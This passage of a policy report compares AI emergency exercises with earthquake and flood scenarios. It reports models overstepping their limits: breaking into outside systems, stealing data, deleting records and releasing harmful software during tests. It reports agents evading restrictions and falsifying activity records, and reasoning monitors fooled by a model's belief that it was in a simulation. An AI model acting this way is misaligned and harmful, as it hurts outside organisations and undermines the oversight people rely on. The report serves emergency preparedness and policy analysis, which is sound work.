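| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to end its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
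| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Eventually recognised that they were real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed what the testers told them. After learning more, it withdrew that explanation in a September assessment and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

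It reached this view partly by replaying the Mythos 5 run from different points and editing the evidence shown to the model. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most replays.

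Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that can block a model while it is working did so reliably. Others, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Officials should therefore be cautious if a developer assures them that its monitors detected nothing.

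The two companies' incidents differ enough that a scenario author can't treat either as typical. OpenAI's agents cooperated in large numbers, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the agent activity records it evaluated. In Anthropic's incidents, each model worked alone and none tried to hide what it had done.

In another incident, a government was running the AI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 4 August AISI reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI describes the actions as sustained and directed at real people and organisations. The British government relies on the institute for technical advice about AI, and in this case the institute also had to explain its own test. The government was not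 running the AI in either Robot Insurgency or FlowGPT.

### What AI could do in tests

Unlike the incidents, which happened by accident, tests can measure what a model can do in conditions the testers choose. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results of attacks by three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's design had gone through a security review and that its builders had not planted a way in.

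GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, never did. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. A model first beat an easier AISI test, on a small and weakly defended network, only in April. A scenario based on what GPT-5.6 Sol can do would already underestimate AI's abilities.

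GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Twelve runs on one network are still a small sample. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would have about a 1-in-20 chance of doing the same:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The test conditions matter more than the sample size. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Hugging Face's defenders, by comparison, noticed their intruders within days and removed them.

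Even with these limits, the results are good support for a scenario that begins with an AI taking over a reasonably secure company network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, Constantin reports. The test doesn't show what would happen next, such as whether a power company's customers would lose electricity or for how long.

A second set of tests concerned people who misuse AI. GAO, the US audit office, found that four major chatbots generated plans for mass-casualty attacks and for attacks on the power grid. A senator plans a hearing in January. Carey (2026), in *GAO*, an article for the firefighters' news site FireRescue1, asks what fire and ambulance crews should train for in light of the finding.

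To answer it, a fire chief would first need to know whether the plans would have worked and whether they contained anything an attacker couldn't easily find elsewhere. Crews would treat the injured in much the same way whether a person or a chatbot had written the plan, so existing mass-casualty exercises remain useful. AI might increase the number of people who could attempt such an attack. The finding that chatbots will write plans is a reason to investigate that, but it doesn't measure any increase.

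### Where the scenarios differed from events

The table compares the assumptions in two of the exercises with the Hugging Face break-in.

| | Robot Insurgency | FlowGPT | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Uncontrolled agents | Criminals using an AI model | A developer's own agents during a test |
| Motive | Unknown | Crime | Passing the test |
| Attribution | Investigators confirm it after a week | Clear from the start | The developer identifies itself |
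| Visible harm | 26 deaths and widespread disruption | Large-scale cyberattacks | Stolen data and credentials |
| Main evidence | Intelligence reports | The developer's own assessment | Records at OpenAI and Hugging Face |

RAND's designers deserve credit for imagining, more than a year before the break-in, agents that nobody had directed. The Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 simulation of a possible loss of control at an AI company came closer to the origin of the July incident. The real agents had a much narrower aim than taking over factories and caused far less damage.

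A scenario can also still realistically start with deliberate misuse, as CISA's exercises and FlowGPT did. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers.

The players in Robot Insurgency were right to want faster attribution. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it knew that an autonomous system was responsible but not which model powered it or who was running it. The answer came four days later, after OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating a different alert. In Anthropic's incidents, the organisations it first contacted learned from Anthropic that its model had broken into their systems. Victims might have been left without an answer if the developer had kept worse records or chosen to stay silent, or if the attacker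 had used an open-weight model.

The scenarios were least realistic in how visible they made the harm. Robot Insurgency opens with deaths and failed services, so nobody needs persuading that there is an emergency. At OpenAI, the first signs were an agent's messages, some unauthorised internet use and an outage of an internal service. On 27 June, trained staff looked at an early sign and let the test continue, which was closer to the European players' uncertainty about when a cyberattack becomes a crisis.

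The break-in spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, whereas two of the main organisers of Cascadia Rising had wanted to hold their exercise in normal working hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Both CISA and FlowGPT's designers had foreseen that companies would hold most of the evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that three days after OpenAI's announcement, executives at other AI companies were demanding details that only OpenAI could supply, and that OpenAI would not say when it would publish them. OpenAI took another month to do so. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), pointed out that what policymakers learned depended on voluntary disclosure. IAPS wanted Congress to ask, among other questions, whether OpenAI or Hugging Face had detected the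 breach first. OpenAI's technical report later made clear that Hugging Face had.

METR's investigation was the best outside check, but OpenAI set its scope and could remove any non-public information. METR says that, apart from the omissions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The researchers also acknowledge that they considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some edits, but they stand by their findings.

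A more serious limit for emergency planners is that METR did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident. The timeline of missed warnings therefore relies on OpenAI's own account, although much of it is unflattering to the company. METR has since called for independent investigators to have much deeper access. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further than OpenAI's did, running for at least eight weeks and letting employees share confidential information.

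Hugging Face faced one difficulty that does not appear in the published exercises. Its staff wanted to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Players in Robot Insurgency had expected to need AI for defence, but not that safety filters might block its use. The open-weight model at Hugging Face helped to end the crisis, unlike the one in FlowGPT, which makes the crisis worse. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and check an open-weight model before they need it.

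### The companies' own rehearsals

In October, Curi reported for Axios that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within six to 12 months. These are the opinions of unnamed insiders. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

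The rehearsals Curi describes are mainly about politics. Executives expect the public to turn against AI and Congress to move quickly to restrict it, and they focus their planning on educating members of Congress beforehand. Legislators would make better decisions in a crisis if they already understood the technology, but the companies also want to influence the laws Congress would pass.

A rehearsal of the political reaction starts after the damage is done. It doesn't check whether a night-shift engineer would stop a suspicious test, whether a water company could reach someone at the developer who could help, or how quickly investigators would get the records. Utilities and emergency managers would have to cope with the event the executives fear most, but Curi doesn't mention either taking part. OpenAI says its teams also work through a range of other scenarios, which may cover some of these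 points, but Curi reports no results from them.

The July incident suggests that stopping a model is worth practising. OpenAI ended the test on 20 July and reported three days later that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found another version still in use.

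## How credible AI scenarios could be built: the published proposals compared with the earthquake and flood scenarios

Scenario authors can now base the start of an AI emergency on the documented incidents of 2026. ShakeOut had a similar basis, because geologists knew how the San Andreas Fault had broken before. Most of the work on ShakeOut went into working out what the earthquake would do to buildings, pipes, businesses and people. The designers of the public AI exercises have mostly skipped that work. Several researchers have proposed ways to do parts of it for AI, but most of the proposals are still untested.

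In a presentation on HayWired, Cox, Johnson and Terentieff (2018) listed the principles behind such a scenario. It should describe one large but plausible event that people need to be ready for. Those who build it should use the best science on the hazard, combine many disciplines, seek consensus among leading experts, work with local partners and present the results in a form that suits the user. Terentieff came from one such partner, the East Bay's water utility.

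The table compares scenarios of this kind with three AI exercises. "None described" means that the organisers mention no such work in their public accounts, though they may have done some.

| Stage | ShakeOut and ARkStorm | CISA, 2024 | Robot Insurgency | FlowGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the event | Fault history; two recorded storms | Current threats and informed guesses | Designers' judgement | International scientific review of AI |
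| Modelling the hazard | Simulated shaking, rain and runoff | None described | None described | Evidence from the same review |
| Turning it into damage | HAZUS, special studies and panels of operators | None described | 26 deaths, with no published reasoning | None described |
| Estimating social effects | Lost business; in ShakeOut, also deaths and behaviour | None described | None described; players asked for estimates | None described |
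| Settling expert disagreement | Compromises, some with both sides' figures | None described | None described | None described |
| Handing over to planners | Briefings and local versions | Scenario published for others to use | RAND ran it | Its designers ran it |
| Reviewing afterwards | Revised estimates and new editions | Playbook, but no full after-action report | After-action report on four runs | One report on all three sessions |

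The designers of all three AI exercises chose an event, and RAND's teams reviewed what the players said. The designers published much less about the four stages from modelling the hazard to settling expert disagreement, the stages a sceptical engineer or hospital manager would most want to check.

### Choosing the event

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to write AI scenarios for emergency planning. It examined whether the US government could detect an AI emergency and respond in time. In the first scenario, an AI system that speeds up AI research escapes its developer's control. In the second, a foreign power steals a powerful model. In the third, a company publishes a model whose safeguards against biological misuse soon fail. Wasil and colleagues called the scenarios illustrative and did not intend them to be fully accurate or detailed.

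Wasil and colleagues listed their assumptions, such as that AI could greatly accelerate AI research and that developers might be unable to control an agent's goals. A reader who rejects one of these can work out which parts of the scenarios to doubt. ShakeOut allows a similar check because it includes the slip rates and dates behind its earthquake. But geologists had estimated those from physical evidence, while Wasil and colleagues relied heavily on the judgment of many leading researchers that their assumptions were plausible.

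They also drew on FEMA's national risk assessment, in which planners answer three questions:

- Which realistic threats would be hardest for the country to manage?
- What impacts would those threats have?
- What capabilities would the country need?

Wasil and colleagues concentrated on how officials would learn of a threat, pass on the warning and respond. They left largely open the question about impacts, which took up most of the ShakeOut team's effort. In two of their three stories, the developer's own employees are among the first to see the danger. That detail has held up well, since OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

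Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, recommends a more systematic way to look for possible events, a safety engineering method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of the people, teams and software that control each part of the system. For every action in the diagram, they ask whether harm could follow in four cases. For the barrier at a railway crossing, these are that it fails to come down, comes down when it shouldn't, comes down too late, or lifts too early.

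Finally, the analysts write "loss scenarios", which explain what could cause each of these failures. The cause might be a software fault, commercial pressure, or a security team without the authority to stop something. Mylius suggests that AI companies could share their loss scenarios with governments, which could use them to write response plans and tabletop exercises.

The method has a good record in other industries, including aviation and rail. In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius recommends that AI companies start with a pilot. Sharing with governments is still only a suggestion.

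Loss scenarios would help most with the part of an AI emergency that happens inside a company. Analysts using this method look for organisational failures such as the one at OpenAI on 27 June, when staff let the test continue after the alert. They would need other evidence to say what happens to a city's water supply afterwards.

### Borrowing data from other disasters

Earthquake scientists use one set of models to estimate the shaking that a fault's movement would cause, and engineers use another to estimate the damage from that shaking. For AI, tests like those of the UK's AI Security Institute partly fill the role of the first set, because they measure what an AI model can do to a computer network. None of the three exercises in the table came with a published model for estimating the resulting damage.

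The obvious substitute is data from events that resemble an AI failure. In 2025, Brian Jackson of RAND and his colleague Frelinger compared plausible AI incidents with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, and estimated that the AI incidents would cost anywhere from millions of dollars to billions or more. Jackson (2026) uses these estimates in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* to argue that damaging AI accidents may become a normal consequence of adopting the technology. Even the largest of these accidents would fall well below a national catastrophe.

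That range is too wide to help a mayor decide how many generators to buy. But it does draw attention to the events that emergency managers are best equipped to handle, which are more serious than a chatbot's mistake but less serious than human extinction.

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, gives a more exact way to borrow data. Suppose a company replaces one stage of its work with AI and has no record of how often the new system fails. Perrier would start with the record of a comparable machine and add a small chance of something much worse:

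F(t) = (1 − ε) × F₁(t) + ε × F₂(t)

Here F(t) is the probability that the AI stage takes no longer than time t. F₁ is the same probability for the comparable machine, F₂ is that probability in an extreme failure, and ε is the chance that an extreme failure happens.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on ε. If the job normally takes 2 hours, an extreme failure stretches it to 100 hours, and ε is 1 per cent, the average is:

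0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98 hours

If ε is 5 per cent, the average rises to 6.9 hours. Without data on AI failures, experts have to choose ε by judgement, so the formula makes their guess explicit but no more accurate. Perrier also describes how to start with the older system's figures and correct them as records of the AI's performance build up.

Perrier tried the approach on a simulated delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Applying it to a public service would require data on how that service fails and how one failure affects the next.

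ARkStorm shows how wrong a projection based on borrowed data can be. It checked its landslide projection against a second storm and found it far too low in one county and far too high in another. People writing AI scenarios may have no second event to check against.

### Asking insurers what it would cost

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work between two groups. One would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and the other, made up of insurance underwriters, would estimate how likely each catastrophe was and what it would cost. This way, nobody would have to judge the plausibility of their own story. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and both groups would repeat the work regularly.

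The US government already asks insurers to do part of this. Under its terrorism insurance programme, companies receive a description of an invented attack and estimate their losses. Carpenter and colleagues quote one about a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, which specifies the time, the street corner and the neighbourhoods contaminated. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and claims from injured workers. They have therefore practised estimating losses from a detailed invented event, though not one involving AI.

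Insurers would miss much of the harm if they counted only their own payouts. In ARkStorm, insurance covers about 3 to 4 per cent of the estimated loss. Families who lose water for a week may have no claim.

Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model. In its simplest form, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

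Both the number of events, N, and the size of each loss, Z, are uncertain. The model divides possible events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who uses only the historical record in effect assumes that the other two groups cause no losses. As authors think of more events and underwriters assess them, those events move from the third group to the second, and the estimate becomes more complete.

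Suppose, for illustration, that recorded AI incidents cost $10 million a year on average, and that an imagined event has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of costing $50 billion. The imagined event would add an average of $50 million a year, or five-sixths of the total. An error in its probability could therefore change the total by more than the cost of all the recorded incidents. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriters to reduce such errors by giving little weight to implausible stories. They have proposed the process and studied it mathematically, but have not reported a trial with real underwriters.

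### Effects on people

Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to know how much harm their own emergency measures would do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) explains why the answer could affect whether leaders act in time. Its framework covers catastrophes in which regaining control of an AI is extremely costly but still possible. Responders would first contain the system by cutting off what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or, in the worst case, electricity. They would restore these only after removing the threat.

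Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a shutdown on this scale could itself be a disaster, because supply chains could fail and patients could lose life support. He therefore recommends strengthening food, medicine and power supplies beforehand. Besides saving lives, this could make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because they would know the country could survive it.

He ranks shutdowns in three classes of severity but doesn't calculate what any of them would do to a particular city. HayWired came closer by calculating how long telephone networks would last on batteries and generators. Much of its method would apply to a power cut with any cause.

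To predict how people would behave, the ShakeOut scenario drew on half a century of research into real disasters, while the designers of AI exercises have mostly watched people play roles. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) gives a good reason to be careful about inferring real behaviour from what players do. It describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. The sessions ran from 2020 to 2024 and took almost 200 hours.

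Most players came from the United States and Europe and were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The facilitators couldn't tell whether the more confident performances were more accurate. Even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. If players struggle to imitate familiar politicians, their guesses about how a foreign government would react to a runaway AI deserve even less weight.

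Disaster research may indicate how neighbours would help each other during a long blackout. But it can't show whether people would trust official messages during a large AI emergency, because no country has been through one.

### When experts disagree

The ShakeOut team printed both sides' figures when engineers disagreed about how many high-rises would collapse. But Lucy Jones, the project's chief scientist, has since advised scenario authors to involve stakeholders in estimating losses and to "keep the fights internal" (slides for CRESCENT, an earthquake research centre in the Pacific Northwest, 2026).

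The advice makes sense for a public campaign, because people may use a dispute among experts as a reason to do nothing, but it would suit an AI scenario less well. AI researchers already argue in public about whether a loss of control could happen at all, so scenario authors who hid the argument would seem to have picked a side. Emergency managers also need to know which figures the experts would defend and which were compromises.

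RAND has tested a formal way to collect conflicting opinions about AI. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes an online Delphi study with 24 American experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately over several rounds and normally see a summary of the group's answers before they reconsider their own.

The experts in RAND's study assessed 11 types of legal and policy measures over three rounds, and were generally not very optimistic about the measures' feasibility. They did not estimate what an AI incident would do to a hospital or a power company. The study shows that AI experts will take part in an assessment with several rounds.

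ARkStorm rejected the Delphi method partly on the grounds that it would take too long. RAND completed its three rounds in January and February 2025, so collecting the opinions need not be slow. Publication took until March 2026, however, which is a long time in AI.

### Handing a scenario to emergency planners

According to *Research for Stakeholders*, ShakeOut's scientific backing attracted many participants to the Golden Guardian exercise. Good evidence can therefore help recruit participants as well as make a scenario more accurate. This matters for AI exercises because water companies and hospitals have rarely taken part in the public ones.

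RAND's teams ran their own AI exercises and had no outside planners to give them to. An emergency manager who received an AI scenario today might also have no plan to test with it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no common view among governments and companies of the warning signs.

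Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. The FlowGPT players had a similar problem when they couldn't agree on what counted as a national crisis. The two reports aren't fully independent, because van Soest co-wrote both. Somani and colleagues also want developers to write down when staff must escalate a problem, and to hold regular exercises to check that staff do so. OpenAI adopted an escalation rule of this kind after the break-in at Hugging Face, but it covers only the company's own decisions.

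Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that organisations prepare to respond together by telling each other in advance what they would do if a certain event happened and how they would reach that decision. Mengesha takes the idea from nuclear safety, pandemic planning and the protection of critical infrastructure. Such an exchange could expose conflicts like the one in Cascadia Rising, where several organisations each expected to receive water first.

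Mengesha also explains that companies may not do this work on their own, because each would pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefits. That suggests a government would have to fund the work or require it.

For Britain, the most detailed proposals come from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. CLTR published them in September 2025 as *Preparing for AI security incidents*. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Nathan Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that the think tank took Britain's approach to biological security as its model and set four objectives:

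- **Anticipation:** the government gets information about threats from advanced AI and uses it for risk assessment and scenario planning.
- **Prevention:** government and companies manage the threats they know about.
- **Preparation:** the government regularly tests the whole country's readiness, with leading AI companies taking part.
- **Response:** the government has legal powers to make AI companies act quickly in an emergency.

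The powers would include obtaining information from companies and restricting access to a model. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that without new powers officials might pull levers and find they were "not really attached to anything". Exercises can hide this problem, because players usually assume that a company ordered to restrict a model will obey.

The think tank made 34 proposals. Its approach is partly a concession, because Shaffer Shane expects more dangerous models to be in wider use than he would like and wants the government to prepare for the consequences. The measures the government announced in October 2026 have a similar aim, but officials can't use a power until Parliament has granted it.

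The United States has a similar gap between reporting AI incidents and managing them. The Future Society, a non-profit, notes that California, New York and the EU now require AI incidents to be reported, but no US federal plan covers what happens when a system becomes dangerously capable. Its staff work with federal and state officials to test how well existing AI laws would work in a national security crisis.

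Someone in government also has to be responsible for the plan. Wasil and colleagues proposed an American office for AI emergencies, which would write plans, set triggers for using them and keep the contact details of people at AI companies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), an international group of AI experts, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, called on governments in September 2024 to create institutions for AI emergency preparedness. China could assign the work to its emergency system, which already covers AI.

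### Whether exercises improve real responses

The USGS has reviewed its own scenarios more thoroughly than anyone has publicly reviewed an AI exercise. For *The Science Application for Risk Reduction (SAFRR) Scenario Retrospective 2006–21*, an evaluation team interviewed people, collected media and academic references to the scenarios, and looked for examples of their use in hazard plans. The team reported what had helped and hindered the scenarios, and developed a tool for evaluating others. People writing AI scenarios could try the tool, although the team designed it for natural hazards.

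This kind of review can show that planners used a scenario, but it is much harder to show that they then handled a disaster better. Ideally, researchers would compare how similar organisations that had and hadn't held an exercise handled the same disaster. But large disasters are rare, and the organisations that volunteer for exercises may be better run to begin with.

Researchers can more easily measure how people perform during the exercise itself. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers (2026) studied what predicts success in tabletop cybersecurity exercises. The results can help a teacher improve the next session, but a team that does well in a classroom may still struggle during an actual attack.

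Another common measure is how players' beliefs change. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw some players of Intelligence Rising change their views on AI considerably. An independent specialist led the questioning for their study, which helped, but the three people questioned were the game's own senior facilitators. They could describe what happened during the game better than what players did after returning to work.

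More direct evidence comes from the few exercises that were followed by a real event. Officials rewrote a confusing briefing during the 2024 solar storm because an exercise that week had exposed the problem. Before Katrina, officials in New Orleans had recognised that they needed buses but had not arranged them. These cases suggest that an exercise helps when someone with the necessary authority and money fixes a specific fault before the disaster. They are too few to show how often that happens, and none involved AI.

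### Few past incidents

AI differs from natural hazards in ways that could make the comparison misleading. The most basic difference is that AI lacks a historical record. When ShakeOut was written, scientists knew roughly how often the southern San Andreas Fault produces a large earthquake. The USGS can also publish earthquake scenarios alongside a national seismic hazard model, as *Earthquake scenario development* (2024) describes, but AI has no equivalent model.

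Jones advises, "Don't use probabilities", since the aim is a plausible scenario. This works well for someone running an exercise, because players have to deal with the event whatever its odds, but it only partly helps someone choosing the event. The ShakeOut team chose the San Andreas partly because other faults produce large earthquakes far less often. Someone writing an AI scenario has no comparable frequencies for deciding between a failed data centre and a runaway agent.

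Carpenter and colleagues reply that the record would be a poor guide even if it were longer, because people tend to assume that the worst thing they have seen is the worst that can happen. They contrast AI with drug testing, where doctors already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, there may be harms that no one has thought of yet.

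The record of smaller incidents is growing. The AI Incident Database listed fewer than 100 a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Globaia. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) links the increase to wider use of AI and draws lessons from the recorded cases. These cases can show how AI systems fail and who notices, but they are less useful for estimating the odds of a disaster. Seismologists can extrapolate from small earthquakes to large ones because the two occur in fairly regular proportions, but nobody has established a similar pattern for AI.

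### Opponents that adapt

A criminal, or an AI agent trying to avoid a shutdown, might adapt to what responders do, whereas an earthquake doesn't. A scenario with a fixed sequence of events would then give players a false sense of which responses work.

Gruetzemacher separates two kinds of incident. In an accidental loss of control, such as when automated systems interact too fast for people to supervise, the trouble ends once someone disconnects them from each other. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for these cases, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. In an adversarial loss of control, the AI works against the response, so officials need a planned series of increasingly severe measures and must keep checking whether each has worked.

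Earthquake scenarios are a reasonable model for accidental incidents. For adversarial ones, authors can estimate the damage from one attack, as American insurers do for terrorism, but they would need a game with an active opponent to find out how the attack might change in response. Some events will not fit neatly into either category, as Gruetzemacher accepts. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face got around their restrictions deliberately, but mainly to pass a test.

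### Models that change too quickly

Jones and other scientists are rebuilding ShakeOut and plan to release the new version in early 2028, almost 20 years after the original. An AI scenario that took even two years to write could describe models that nobody uses any more.

Reusing scenarios can save some of the work. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) reports that once designers have specified a scenario well, they can run it for a new group with little extra effort by adjusting details and correcting what went wrong last time. AI tools helped them write variations of injects and find gaps, but couldn't replace a designer's judgement about what the players needed to learn. These were training exercises, so updating a scenario about a city's infrastructure would probably take more work.

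Scenario authors can also assume models more capable than today's. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster than they expected, partly to surprise players and partly to keep world politics familiar. To their chagrin, the faster version proved more accurate than their forecast. This supports setting an AI's abilities somewhat ahead of the present, though one game isn't enough to determine how far ahead.

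The parts of a scenario that describe a city last longer than the parts that describe an AI model, but they also go out of date. The team rebuilding ShakeOut is adding evacuation and air pollution, and its reasons for the rebuild include home working, new development near the fault and the strengthening of buildings since 2008. These changes built up over nearly two decades, so someone writing an AI scenario could keep a good study of a city's water system for years while replacing the AI model at the start of the story.

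### Evidence that companies control

Outsiders can't inspect an unreleased AI model without its developer's permission, whereas geologists can study a fault by digging a trench across it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed in 2024 that AI research had become much more secretive, and that people with only public information probably had a limited or mistaken understanding of it.

The published proposals range from voluntary to compulsory sharing. Mylius's suggestion depends on companies volunteering descriptions of their own weaknesses. The companies have already agreed to share some information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is used in practice.

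Wasil and colleagues proposed resident inspectors, like those at American nuclear plants, and regular government interviews with AI companies' employees. Somani and colleagues suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would go further and give a government agency the authority to investigate the causes of an incident. METR's investigators gained access to OpenAI in 2026, but only after a serious incident and on terms the company had agreed to.

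The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns against treating information sharing and incident reporting as the same thing, because the result could be hard to enforce and could discourage cooperation. Scenario authors need a steady supply of lessons and near misses, so a law that requires reports within 72 hours helps them less than it helps an emergency centre, which needs to hear about a particular event immediately.

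Companies outside AI can be secretive too. ARkStorm had to do without information from northern California's main electricity company. Information from other utilities was an acceptable substitute because power companies use similar equipment. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a scenario author who is refused by one has fewer others to ask.

### Details that could help attackers

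The ShakeOut team could publish exactly how the fault breaks because nobody can use the information to cause an earthquake. An equally detailed account of an AI-assisted break-in might help someone repeat it.

The American terrorism insurance scenarios suggest a partial answer. Insurers could estimate their losses in Atlanta from where the bomb went off and where the contamination spread, without knowing how the attackers got the radioactive material. Similarly, a hospital manager needs to know which systems have stopped and for how long, but not how the intruder got in.

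If a scenario leaves out the method of attack, readers can't check for themselves whether the attack is possible. ARkStorm supports its estimate of power cuts with a utility's confidential study, which readers can't check either. Independent tests can help. For example, an author can cite the AI Security Institute's results on the Zero Energy network, along with their limits, as evidence for the start of a scenario without describing how the models took over the network.
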